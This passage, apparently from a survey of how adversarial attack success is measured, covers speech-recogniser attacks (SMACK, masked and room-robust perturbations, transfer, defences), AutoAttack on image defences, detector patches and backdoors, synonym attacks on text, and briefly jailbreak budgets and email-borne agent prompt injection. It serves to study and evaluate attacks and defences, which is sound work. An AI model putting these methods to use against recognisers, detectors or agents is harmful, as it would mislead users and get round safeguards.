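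A later Armory test used target phrases that contradict the speaker, such as "he is a bad person" for "he is a good person", and measured how often the transcript contradicted what the speaker had said:

| Recogniser | No attack | 40 dB | 30 dB | 20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a defence | 5% | 53% | 95% | 98% |
| With a defence | 7% | 34% | 79% | 96% |

At 40 dB the defence prevented more than a third of the contradictions, but a test at 20 dB alone would have made it look nearly useless. Armory's developers later told users to avoid the software version used for this test because of a build error, so the exact figures may be unreliable. Current work on defences also covers a range of budgets. *TransferBreaker* uses 27 dB (4.5% of the carrier's amplitude) for its main tests and reports that its defence still works from 17 to 37 dB (14% to 1.4%).

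### What listeners notice

Peak and energy don't measure what people hear, so researchers also use scores of perceived quality. The mean opinion score is the average of listeners' ratings from 1 to 5. PESQ and the newer POLQA predict how listeners would rate the altered recording by comparing it with the original. UTMOS and NISQA are neural networks that predict a rating from the altered recording alone.

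These predictions can miss differences that people hear. In Wilbrand Peña and colleagues' tests, UTMOS gave GATAS 4.47 and PGD 4.44, but listeners rated them 4.81 and 3.73. The tests used only ten listeners and ten clips per attack, but a gap of more than a point is large on a five-point scale.

A masking model and a quality score can also give conflicting results. Makarov and colleagues kept the energy limit fixed and tightened the masking rule, from a tolerance of 40 dB above the threshold of hearing to none. This should have made the perturbation harder to notice, but the POLQA score of the perturbed recordings fell from 2.98 to 2.55. The attack also became much less successful, as its word error rate against the attacker's sentence rose from 0.20 to 1.37.

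In 2019, Qin and colleagues recruited 80 listeners online to test what people notice, and excluded three who failed questions with obvious answers. Each listener answered 20 questions in one of three tasks: saying whether a clip contained any background noise, picking the more natural of two versions of a clip, or saying whether two clips were identical. Listeners wore headphones and could replay clips as often as they liked. Qin and colleagues also repeated the tasks with perturbations designed to survive the echoes of a room.

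| Recording | Attack success rate | Noise reported | Clean version preferred | Judged identical to the clean version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 19% | – | 85% |
| Carlini and Wagner's method | 100% (file) | 66% | 82% | 24% |
| Masked | 100% (file) | 23% | 66% | 76% |
| Clean, further round | – | 6% | – | – |
| Room-robust | 63–65% (simulated rooms) | 100% | 97% | 5% |
| Room-robust and masked | 50% (simulated rooms) | 83% | 89% | 29% |

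The older method and the masked one both succeeded every time, but listeners reported noise in 66% of the older method's clips, 23% of the masked clips and 19% of the clean ones. The difference between masked and clean clips was not statistically significant. This task is the closest to a real attack, because a victim hears one recording and has nothing to compare it with. The masked perturbations were easier to detect when listeners heard the masked and clean versions side by side. They preferred the clean version 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

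Making the perturbations survive simulated rooms made them far more noticeable. Listeners said the room-robust clips contained noise 100% of the time, and masking reduced this only to 83%. Masking also lowered the success rate. For 19% of the recordings, the search found no masked perturbation that worked in all eight random test rooms. If the 50% success rate excludes those recordings, the rate over all recordings would be about 40%.

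Listeners thought clean speech was noisy 19% of the time in the original tests and 6% in the further round. Qin and colleagues think the obviously noisy clips in the further round made clean speech sound cleaner by contrast. Listeners' reports therefore depend on what else they hear, so a result such as "noise reported in 23% of clips" is informative only when compared with the figure for clean clips from the same test.

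### Attacks that no norm describes

In SMACK, Yu and colleagues regenerate the speech instead of adding noise to a recording. Their synthesiser keeps the words and the speaker's voice but changes the prosody (pitch, timing and loudness). A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best of many candidates, searches for a prosody that makes the recogniser output the target phrase. A finer search then adjusts the result. The attacker needs only a speech recogniser's transcripts to attack it.

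Norms and SNR are nearly meaningless for a change in timing. If the speaker pauses for an extra tenth of a second after the first word, a listener hears only a pause, but almost every later sample differs from the original. Subtracting one recording from the other then leaves a signal about as loud as speech. The difference between two unrelated signals of equal energy has twice the energy of either, which gives an SNR of −3 dB and means that the perturbation is measured as louder than the original recording.

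Yu and colleagues made the NISQA speech-quality score part of their search for attacks instead of limiting the size of the change to the audio. Across five recognisers, including Google's and Microsoft's, 84.9% of attacks on average produced the exact target phrase. Against speaker recognition systems, 99.2% of attacks were accepted as the chosen speaker. The attacks on recognisers had an average NISQA score of 3.31, which is similar to ordinary speech, but some recordings scored lower. Quality and success varied with the command. "Open the door" succeeded every time with a score of 3.46, while "make a credit card payment" succeeded 80% of the time with a score of 2.95.

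In a listening test with 168 people, SMACK's recordings averaged a rating of 3.58, compared with 3.77 for the originals and 1.89 for Carlini and Wagner's method. When listeners wrote down what they heard, they got 4.7% of the words wrong for SMACK and 18.8% for Carlini and Wagner's method. The test used only four clips of each kind, so the results may not hold for other recordings.

Wilbrand Peña and colleagues ran an untargeted version of SMACK against a different recogniser, and listeners rated its recordings only 1.31. The researchers believe that SMACK's search works poorly without a target phrase. The 2023 rating doesn't carry over to this new setting. An attack that doesn't limit the size of its changes needs a new quality test whenever its goal or the recogniser changes.

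### Queries, time and money

GATAS and SMACK took almost the same time per recording, but GATAS made 17 times as many queries. The extra queries matter little to an attacker with a copy of the recogniser. SMACK would be far cheaper to use against an online service that charges for each query, and less likely to get the attacker blocked by one that looks for suspicious users. PGD needed only 200 queries and 16 seconds because it could use the recogniser's gradients, which an attacker on an online service doesn't have.

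Average query counts may leave out failures. Yu and colleagues report that their successful SMACK attacks on a speech recogniser took 1,157 queries on average. An older black-box attack that adds noise took 9,620 on a sample of the same recordings and target phrases. About 15% of SMACK's attacks failed, however, and failed attacks use queries too. If 85 attacks succeeded after 1,157 queries each and 15 gave up after, say, 5,000, the attacker would have used about 2,040 queries for each success.

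He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, avoid this problem in their tests of jailbreaks by counting the full budget for every request that fails. They also plot success against the number of queries to the attacked model. On one model, they compared an attack that uses a second language model to refine its prompts with one that sends random variations of the request. With five queries per request, the success rate was 60.5% for the refined prompts and 43.5% for the random variations. After 100 queries, the random variations were ahead, at 96.0% to 91.5%.

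He et al. argue against combining queries and computation into one total. Outsiders don't know how much computation a commercial model uses per query, and an attacker with plenty of computing power may still lose their account after too many suspicious requests. He et al. therefore count calls to the attacker's own language model separately.

When the attacker prepares the audio offline, an attack mainly takes computing time. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* reports 50 search steps and about 10 seconds per recording. Preparing 999 recordings took about 2.8 hours on one graphics processor (GPU), or roughly 4 hours with loading and testing included. The search for Protopopov's best over-the-air sound took 11.5 hours and reached a masking weight of only 0.15, out of an intended 1. Computing time limited how well the attack could be hidden, because the number of steps grew exponentially with the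 weight. Protopopov gave up after 10,000 steps, which took just over two days.

Queries and computing time can both be converted into money:

cost per success = (queries × price per query + GPU hours × price per hour) / number of successes

If a GPU costs $2 an hour and a query to a speech service costs a tenth of a cent, the 999 recordings would cost about $8 to prepare and test, or less than a cent each, while Protopopov's one sound would cost $23. The queries for one successful SMACK attack would cost $1.16, compared with $9.62 for the older attack, not counting computing time or failed attacks.

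## What is lost between models, rooms and devices

Most of the attack success rates so far come from sound files that researchers fed straight into the recogniser on which they had prepared the attack. Somebody who wants to open a stranger's front door has to play the sound in a room, to a device whose software they probably can't inspect, and the assistant then has to act on the transcript. Some attacks fail at each of these steps, so the end-to-end success rate is a product of four rates:

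P(success) = P(found) × P(survives | found) × P(decoded | found and survives) × P(acted on | found, survives and decoded)

The bar means "given that". The first rate is the share of cases in which the search finds a perturbation that works on the attacker's own model. The second is the share of those perturbations that still work on that model after passing through the room or the telephone line. Researchers can measure this rate by feeding the re-recorded sound back into the same model. The third is the share of those sounds that the target system transcribes as the target phrase. The fourth is the share of those transcripts on which the application does what the attacker wants.

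Suppose an attacker starts with 200 recordings and the target phrase "unlock the front door":

| Stage | Cases entering | Cases passing | Rate at this stage | Share of the original 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The search finds a perturbation | 200 | 180 | 90% | 90% |
| It still works after playback in the room | 180 | 108 | 60% | 54% |
| The target device transcribes the phrase | 108 | 27 | 25% | 13.5% |
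| The lock opens | 27 | 18 | 67% | 9% |

A paper about the search could accurately report a 90% success rate and a paper about the lock 67%, although the whole attack works only 9% of the time. If the assistant also accepts near misses such as "unlock front door", the total is 18 plus the doors it opens that way.

Researchers can multiply the success rates of successive stages only if they measure each rate on the cases that passed the previous stage. Suppose that, of 100 perturbed files, 60 still work on the attacker's model after playback in a room, and 50 work on the target device when fed in as files. Multiplying gives 30%, but the share that passes both tests could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. It would be near 50% if the same loud perturbations did well in both tests. A file that passes both tests might still fail when played across a room to the target device.

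The stage at which an attack fails also determines whether another attempt will help. Playing the sounds again may succeed for some of the 72 that failed because of the room, since a passing lorry or a badly placed loudspeaker won't spoil every playback. It will help less with the 81 that the target device decodes differently, because the same model will usually produce the same output from the same sound.

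### From a file to a simulated room

Qin and colleagues measured the first two stages in 2019, on Lingvo, an encoder-decoder recogniser that was among the best of its time. They counted only exact matches with the target phrase. For comparison, they measured how often Lingvo transcribed ordinary speech perfectly:

| Recording | Test | Exact match | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | File | 58.60% | 4.47% |
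| Ordinary speech | Simulated rooms | 31.37% | 15.42% |
| Masked perturbation | File | 100% | 0% |
| Masked perturbation | Simulated rooms | 0% | – |
| Room-robust perturbation | Simulated rooms | 62.96% | 14.45% |
| Room-robust, slightly louder | Simulated rooms | 64.64% | 13.83% |
| Room-robust and masked | Simulated rooms | 49.65% | 22.98% |

The tests on audio files used 1,000 recordings, and the tests in simulated rooms used 100. The success rates of Carlini and Wagner's method and the masked perturbations both fell from 100% on files to 0% in the simulated rooms. Including simulated rooms in the search for perturbations raised the success rate to 63%.

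The echoes also damaged ordinary speech, cutting the share of perfect transcripts by nearly half. In the simulated rooms, Lingvo produced the attacker's phrase from the room-robust recordings twice as often as it transcribed ordinary speech perfectly. Some of the 37% that failed would probably have failed with any sentence. The word error rate of 14.45% is an average over all the room-robust recordings, including the successful ones, which have no errors. If the target phrases were of similar length, the failed recordings had an average word error rate of about 39%, so many of their transcripts were not close to the target phrase.

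The 63% applies to rooms like those the attacker expected. Qin and colleagues prepared the perturbations using 1,000 simulated rooms and tested them in 100 others drawn from the same range of sizes, positions and echo times. A real room may fall outside that range, and the simulation covered only echoes, not the loudspeaker or microphone.

The last row is harder to interpret because the search found no working masked version for 19% of the room-robust recordings, and it is unclear whether the 49.65% includes them. In their text, Qin and colleagues give a success rate of around 50% for the other 81%, but the caption of their results table gives the number of recordings as 100.

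The 49.65% success rate is consistent with both 100 and 81 recordings, so it doesn't show which number is right. Qin and colleagues must have tested each recording in several rooms, because testing 100 recordings once each would make every rate a whole percentage. If they tested all 100 recordings in all 100 test rooms, 49.65% would be 4,965 successes out of 10,000. If they tested only 81 recordings, it could be 4,022 successes out of 8,100, which also rounds to 49.65%.

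The two readings lead to different conclusions about what it costs to hide the perturbation:

| | The 49.65% covers all 100 recordings | The 49.65% covers only the 81 |
|---|---|---|
| Success over all 100, counting the 19 as failures | 49.65% | 40.2% |
| Success among the 81 | Up to 61.3% | 49.65% |

On the first reading, masking may have barely reduced success on the 81 recordings, since 61.3% is close to the 62.96% before masking. Nearly all the loss would then come from the 19 recordings that couldn't be masked. On the second reading, masking lowered success by about 13 percentage points even on the recordings that could be masked. An attacker could also keep the more audible version of the other 19. If those succeeded at the pre-masking rate of 62.96%, the overall rate on the second reading would be about 52%, but listeners would easily notice the noise in almost one recording in five.

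### Files, telephone lines and air

Abdullah and colleagues classify attacks by how the audio reaches the system. Over-the-line attacks deliver it as a file, without loss. Over-the-air attacks play it through a loudspeaker into a microphone, and telephone attacks send it through a call. A fourth group covers other lossy routes, such as MP3 compression. The researchers consider survival over the air or by telephone the strongest evidence, followed by survival of MP3 compression and then success with a file.

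Abdullah and colleagues listed 18 attacks in 2020, of which nine had worked only as audio files, eight had worked over the air and one had worked by telephone. The telephone attack, Kenansville, is untargeted. Only two of the nine white-box attacks had worked over the air. Results over the air also depend on the setting, so Abdullah and colleagues want researchers to note the distance, the background noise and the equipment. Each loudspeaker and microphone strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, so an attack may work with one pair of devices and fail with another.

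*Beyond Waveform Robustness* tests an untargeted attack over the air. The attack resynthesises the speech instead of adding noise to it. In an indoor test, a loudspeaker played recordings of 100 sentences from three speakers, and smartphones re-recorded them. The word error rate was 78.23% for the attacked speech and 7.45% for the control, ordinary speech played in the same way, so the playback itself caused at most a small part of the errors.

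The test doesn't show how much of the attack's effect the room removed. The same attack had a word error rate of 75.43% on Whisper-small when the speech was supplied as files, slightly lower than over the air, but the files came from a collection of audiobooks and not from those three speakers. Liu and colleagues' GhostPrefix results have a similar limitation, because the digital and over-the-air tests used different phrases. Testing one set of recordings with and without the attack, both as files and over the air, would show how much of the effect the room removed.

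### Transfer between speech recognisers

An attacker who can't inspect the target system can prepare the sound on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers to the target. This often works with image classifiers. In 2020 Abdullah and colleagues tested it on speech, giving the attacker nearly every advantage. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. They also trained more copies with the same seed. They chose 98 recordings that all the models transcribed correctly, and used Carlini and Wagner's method to make 17,243 perturbed versions for 11 target phrases, such as "open the door".

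None of the 17,243 recordings produced its target phrase on another copy of the model, and the phrase was never among the ten most probable transcripts. A further 239,968 recordings made with PGD also failed, a total that excludes 64,293 recordings the paper lists for "open the door". Abdullah and colleagues attribute the failures to graphics processors, whose calculations are not exactly repeatable, so even training runs with the same seed produce slightly different models.

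The 17,243 recordings are not independent tests, because they are all variations on 98 original recordings, 11 phrases and one design of recogniser. If they were independent, the true transfer rate would very probably be below 0.02%. The result is convincing for DeepSpeech but much weaker evidence about other designs.

The transfer rate also depends on the target phrase. Abdullah and colleagues repeated the test with an easier target, the recogniser's second most probable transcript. For "Mary had a little lamb", that might be "Mary belittled a lamb". The transfer rate was 6.5% for perturbations that only just worked on the surrogate and 40% for louder ones that worked with high confidence. For the third most probable transcript, the rates were 3% and 31%. The transfer rate between near-identical models ranged from 0% to 40%, depending on how much the attacker wanted to change the transcript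 and how loud the perturbation was.

In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022) changed one part of a recogniser at a time to find out what stops attacks from transferring. With DeepSpeech, transfer stayed at 0% whatever they changed, so they built a much smaller recogniser for the spoken digits one to nine and trained five copies of each version. The smaller recogniser had about 250,000 parameters, compared with millions in DeepSpeech.

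| Version of the digit recogniser | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| Original | 42% |
| Trainable layers instead of fixed mel-scale features | 60% |
| No recurrent network (the part that carries context from frame to frame) | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording instead of a character per frame | 99% |
| Larger vocabulary | 19% |
| More words per recording | 4% |
| Images of handwritten digits instead of sound | 19% |

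A sequence is much harder to transfer than a single label, as the difference between 42% and 99% shows. If each of 20 characters independently had a 90% chance of transferring, the whole phrase would transfer only 12% of the time. Real recognisers use much larger networks and handle long sequences and large vocabularies, so it is unsurprising that whole phrases almost never transfer.

The success rates themselves don't apply to real attacks. The attack on the digit recogniser had no limit on loudness, and because there were only nine digits, a random mistake that produced another digit would match the attacker's target one time in eight.

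Some newer recognisers are exceptions to the near-zero rate of 2020. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) and *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models* both report targeted attacks that transfer between self-supervised models such as wav2vec 2.0, which first learn from large amounts of speech without transcripts and are then trained to transcribe.

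Transfer is also likely if the target system descends from the surrogate model. Recordings made with CommanderSong, an attack that hides commands in music, worked on Kaldi and on iFlytek's commercial recogniser, but not on DeepSpeech. Abdullah and colleagues guessed in 2020 that iFlytek had fine-tuned a Kaldi model, meaning that it had trained the model further on its own data.

*TransferBreaker* tested this situation directly, with untargeted attacks in three languages on fine-tuned copies of four public models, including two versions of Whisper. The attacker prepared each perturbation on the public model and never queried the fine-tuned copy. The perturbations were at least 27 dB quieter than the speech, but they raised the copies' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. The average for the public models under attack was about 136%, so the attacks lost some of their effect in the transfer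 but still made the copies' transcripts useless. A company that fine-tunes Whisper and keeps the result secret is therefore much less protected than it might think.

### Two results that seem to disagree

Two papers from June 2026 appear to reach opposite conclusions about transfer between different designs. *Hearing the Unspoken* found practically no transfer to Whisper, while *Beyond Waveform Robustness* found a good deal of transfer from Whisper to other recognisers. Both used untargeted attacks and English audiobooks, and both measured word error rate, but they differed in almost everything else:

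| | *Hearing the Unspoken* | *Beyond Waveform Robustness* |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate model | wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT, both CTC models | Whisper-small |
| Change to the sound | Added noise at 20 dB | Speech resynthesised from altered features |
| Part of the recording changed | Three seconds | All of it |
| Highest error on the surrogate | 35.63% | 75.43% |
| Error on other CTC models | Up to 19.05% | 39.80% (HuBERT), 42.12% (wav2vec 2.0) |
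| Error on another Whisper model | 4.10–5.31% (Whisper-small; about 4% without an attack) | 52.96% (Whisper-large) |

Both papers can be right because they tested transfer in opposite directions, and it doesn't have to be equally strong both ways. One tested transfer from CTC models to Whisper, and the other from Whisper to CTC models and to larger or smaller versions of Whisper. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, perturbations made on wav2vec 2.0 gave HuBERT an average word error rate of 11.3%, while those made on HuBERT gave wav2vec 2.0 only 8.4%.

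The short window lowers the first paper's figures because the errors in three seconds of noise are averaged over the whole recording. In the strongest transfer setting, HuBERT's word error rate was 19.05% overall, but the median inside the window was 55.6%. Averaging can't explain Whisper's result, because its median error inside the window was 0% in every setting. The short window may still have helped Whisper, since its encoder processes the clean speech on both sides and its decoder can use that context to fill in damaged words.

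The attacker in *Hearing the Unspoken* works in real time and has to guess what the speaker will say next, but this probably doesn't explain the result on Whisper. Giving the attacker a transcript of the coming words hardly changed that result (an average of 4.47% instead of 4.37%). One fixed noise for all recordings scored 4.58%. That noise transferred less well than the real-time attack to HuBERT (8.5% against 11.3%), so the order of the attacks changed with the design of the target model. However, the differences on Whisper are too small for its ranking to be reliable.

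How the attacker changes the sound probably matters more. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* also prepared several noise-based attacks on Whisper-small, and most transferred poorly to the CTC models. Averaged over the models tested, resynthesis beat the strongest of the other attacks by 26.6 percentage points. Resynthesis alone did little harm, with a word error rate of only 6.6% when the search didn't try to cause errors. The gain therefore seems to come from altering features of speech that different recognisers share.

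The two papers also limited the change in ways that can't be converted into each other. One fixed the energy of the added noise, while the other limited how much the speech features could change and required a minimum predicted sound quality. Running the resynthesis attack on wav2vec 2.0 and testing it on Whisper would show whether the direction of transfer or the attack method explains more of the difference in their results.

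### Success against a defended recogniser

A defence adds another place where an attack can fail. The most common defence in this literature is adversarial training, in which developers train the recogniser on perturbed recordings with the correct transcripts. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* tested attacks prepared on the ordinary Whisper-small against four versions that had undergone different kinds of adversarial training:

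| Attack | Word error rate, no defence | Word error rate, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 5.70–5.86% |
| Muting Whisper | 99.52% | 5.94–6.11% |
| VMI-FGSM, a gradient attack designed to transfer | 78.84% | 30.29–39.14% |
| PGD | 61.06% | 8.13–9.80% |
| Resynthesis | 75.43% | 67.23–71.26% |

On the defended models, Muting Whisper, the prefix that makes Whisper stop before it transcribes anything, went from the most damaging attack to the least and had almost no effect. But the prefix came from a search on the undefended model, and nobody searched for a new one that worked on the defended models. The 6% shows only that the old prefix stopped working, and a new one might still work.

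The resynthesis attack wasn't adapted to the defences either, yet its success rate fell by only a few percentage points. The defences had prepared the models for small changes to the waveform, and resynthesis makes a different kind of change. Its success is good evidence that the defences have a gap. The low success rates of the other attacks are weaker evidence that the defences work, because an attacker who knew about the defences could search again for examples that succeed against them.

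Defences also change the baseline error rate. WaveGuard, which transforms the sound before recognition, raised the word error rate on ordinary English speech from 4.75% to 6.76%. The 7.62% for Muting Whisper with WaveGuard is therefore only 0.86 percentage points above the rate for ordinary speech with the same defence. Comparing attacked speech with ordinary speech in this way can also expose mistakes. In the paper's Mandarin tests with the AudioPure defence, the character error rate was 27.67% for ordinary speech and 5.96% for speech attacked with Muting Whisper. An attack is unlikely to improve recognition that much, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong.

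*TransferBreaker* did test an attacker who knew the defence. This attacker applied the same defensive training to the public model, using their own data, and prepared perturbations on the result. Averaged over Polish and Portuguese and three models, the word error rates were:

| Training of the target model | Ordinary speech | Attack prepared on the public model | Attack prepared on the attacker's defended copy |
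|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 13% | 91% | – |
| Adversarial training on attacks against the public model | 15% | 23% | 57% |
| The full TransferBreaker method | 16% | 24% | 43% |

The simpler defence looks slightly better than the full method when judged only by the attack on the public model, but it is 14 percentage points worse against the informed attacker. The full method does better against that attacker because about half of its training perturbations combine the gradients of the public model with those of the model under training, which focuses the training on weaknesses that the two models share. The attacker's defended copy probably has many of the same weaknesses because it also starts from the public model. Even so, the informed attacker caused nearly three times as many errors as there were in ordinary speech, without querying the target model.

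## What counts as success with images, text, software, games and agents

The condition for success can be simpler to state in other fields than in speech recognition, because an image classifier returns a single label and a Go program either wins or loses. Each field also has a rule for which attacks are valid, as speech recognition has its limit on loudness. Without such a rule, an attacker could succeed by painting over the cat in a photo so that a classifier mislabels it, or by deleting a virus's harmful code so that it gets past a scanner.

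| Field | The attack succeeds if | It is valid only if | Usual denominator | Usually reported beside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | The transcript matches the target phrase, or contains any error | The perturbation stays within a limit on loudness | Recordings, or pairs of recording and target phrase | Word error rate, loudness |
| Image classification | The label is wrong, or is the one the attacker chose | No colour value changes by more than a set amount | Test images | Accuracy without an attack |
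| Object detection | The detector misses an object | The change stays on a patch or within a pixel limit | Objects or images | Average precision |
| Text classification | The label is wrong | The text keeps its meaning | Texts the classifier first got right | Human ratings, share of words changed |
| Malicious software | The detector passes the program as harmless | The program still runs and does its harmful work | Malicious programs | Tests of the altered program |
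| Go programs | The attacker wins | Every move is legal | Games | Training cost, amount of search |
| Agents with tools | The agent carries out the attacker's task | The attacker controls only outside text that the agent reads, such as an email | Pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task | Share of users' tasks completed |

A computer can instantly check that an altered image stays within a pixel limit or that a game move is legal. Human readers have to judge whether an altered sentence has kept its meaning, and researchers have to run an altered program to check that it still works. Success rates are least reliable where researchers skip these slower checks.

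### Images and the strongest of several attacks

A digital image stores three colour values for each pixel, each from 0 to 255. In the most common test, the attacker may change each value by up to 8. The test images usually come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories, each with 3,072 colour values. An attack within that limit succeeds if the model labels the image wrongly, so nobody needs to judge whether it worked.

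Studies of defences now mostly report robust accuracy instead of an attack success rate. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier labels correctly and that the attack cannot turn into errors. It converts easily into the share of initially correct images that the attack flipped:

share flipped = 1 − robust accuracy / accuracy without an attack

According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), Madry and colleagues popularised the term for accuracy under one particular attack, PGD with a fixed number of steps. If that attack is weak, the figure overstates the defence's strength. To address this, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It runs four attacks on every image and counts the defence as having failed on that image if any of them succeeds. Two are improved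 versions of PGD with different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and needs only the classifier's scores.

These are their results for four published defences on CIFAR-10, all with a limit of about 8:

| Defence | No attack | PGD, usual loss | PGD, new loss | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Developers' own figure |
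|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89.69% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% | 62.5% |
| B | 92.82% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% | 66.9% |
| C | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| D | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

Two of the attacks reduce defence C's accuracy to zero, although C scores by far the highest of the four defences against PGD with the usual loss. On defence D, FAB had no effect and the black-box Square Attack did best, even though the other three attacks could use the classifier's gradients. AutoAttack's accuracy figure for D is lower than any single attack's because the attacks succeeded on partly different images.

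Defence C could score 89.48% against PGD just by leaving it no gradient to follow. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives the correct label. Suppose a classifier's three highest scores are 300 for the correct label, 100 for the next and 50 for the third. Then p is 1 minus about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to exactly 1. Small changes to the image leave the loss at zero, so PGD has no gradient. If the developer divides every score by 100, the classifier still picks the same label for every image, but p falls to 0.82 and the gradient reappears. Croce and Hein did this with one published defence, and PGD went from ineffective to much more accurate. Their new loss avoids the problem by comparing gaps between scores. In this example it is −(300 − 100)/(300 − 50) = −0.8, and dividing all the scores by 100 doesn't change it.

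AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for 48 of 49 defended models, and the difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 relied on obscured gradients, and that attacks adapted to them got around all seven. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty published defences that later work showed to be ineffective. They argue that only robustness against the strongest attack matters for security.

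AutoAttack is the standard test on *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, but a stronger attack could always lower a classifier's measured accuracy further. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that the leaderboard also lists each defence's best known accuracy, which is its accuracy under the most effective evaluation so far.

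Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined all 186 models on the leaderboard, the newest of which dates from 2024:

| | CIFAR-10, limit 8 | ImageNet, limit 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy of the most robust model | 75.28% | 62.12% |
| Its accuracy without an attack | 93.6% | 78.80% |
| Share of initially correct images flipped | 19.6% | 21.2% |
| Accuracy of the best undefended model, without an attack | 99.50% | 91.00% |

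The robust accuracies differ by 13 percentage points, but AutoAttack flipped about a fifth of the initially correct classifications in both cases. Most of that gap comes from mistakes the ImageNet model makes even without an attack. The last row shows how much accuracy the defence loses when nobody attacks, which Bunzel found that papers on defences rarely report.

Weaker or shortened attacks still make defences look more robust than they are. For one model in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), robust accuracy was 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a trimmed AutoAttack, without FAB and with 40 steps instead of 100, and got accuracies about half a percentage point above the leaderboard's. This matters little for comparisons within the paper, because every model was tested the same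 way, but it could change a close ranking against the leaderboard. An attack can also be so strong that it leaves little difference between models to compare. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) used a milder test for ordinary, undefended classifiers because AutoAttack brought nearly all of them below 10% accuracy.

### Objects that a detector misses

An object detector draws boxes around the things it finds in an image and labels each box. Researchers compare a predicted box with the true one by dividing the area where they overlap by the total area they cover, a ratio known as intersection over union. A prediction usually counts as correct if the ratio is at least 0.5. Average precision combines the fraction of predicted boxes that are correct with the fraction of real objects the detector finds, across all levels of confidence. Many papers measure an attack by how far average precision falls.

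*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this overstates the danger to pedestrians. Suppose an attack makes the detector draw a box around only the top 40% of a person. The ratio is 0.4, so the person counts as missed and the box as a false alarm, but a self-driving car would still brake. The ordinary attack success rate for detectors, the share of objects without a correct box, has the same flaw. Cao and colleagues therefore count a person as hidden only if no predicted box touches them. They count an image as a success if at least one person in it is hidden, because missing even one person is dangerous.

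They pasted printed-style patches onto people in photos and tested them on 11 detectors. Two results for the same older attack, T-SEA, show how much depends on the measure:

| Patch prepared on | Tested on | Average precision under attack | People without a correct box | Images with someone hidden completely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | YOLO v3 | 32.22% | 52.28% | 36.16% |
| YOLO v3 | Faster R-CNN | 53.40% | 42.35% | 47.77% |

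The first attack looks more damaging when measured by average precision or by people missed, but the second looks more damaging when measured by images with someone hidden. In the second row, the supposedly stricter measure is higher than the ordinary one. Cao and colleagues required that no box touch the person, which makes success harder, but they also counted images instead of people, which makes it easier. If a patch hid each of four people in an image independently with a probability of 20%, at least one would be hidden in 59% of images.

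Average precision can also collapse while the detector still finds most objects. *BadDet+* (2026) studies backdoors, in which the attacker tampers with a detector's training so that it reacts to a hidden trigger. In an extreme case, one backdoor lowered average precision to 4.89% but made only 28.65% of objects disappear by the study's own measure. Reporting missed objects and false alarms separately avoids this confusion. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), which attacks detectors for radar images, the patch made the detector miss 41.3% of objects and left it with about one false alarm per image.

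### Text that has to keep its meaning

Readers can see every changed word, whereas a change of a few levels in a pixel is invisible. Attacks on text classifiers therefore have to preserve the meaning, typically by replacing words with synonyms until the label flips. If the new words alter the meaning, the new label may be correct. One attack changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "romantic ride" to "sappy motorbike" in a film review. The classifier then labelled the review negative, and this was counted as a success.

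Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, tested how often this happens. They asked people whether the changes made by two well-known attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the minimum average of 4 that they proposed for a valid attack. Earlier studies had asked readers how similar the two texts were, and readers are likely to give a high score to any pair that differs by only a few words.

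Morris and colleagues then looked for settings that would meet this standard. TextFooler already compares words and whole sentences numerically and rejects replacements that are too different. They used human ratings to choose stricter cut-offs, added a grammar checker, and ran the same search again on BERT, a language model widely used for classification at the time.

| Texts | Success before | Success after | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after |
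|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% | – | – |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% | – | – |

Most of the drop came from the limit on single words. Removing that limit raised success on the Yelp reviews from 5.3% to 74.6%, while removing the grammar checker raised it only to 5.8%. The low figures probably understate what a careful attacker could do, because a numerical cut-off strict enough to remove most bad replacements will also remove some good ones.

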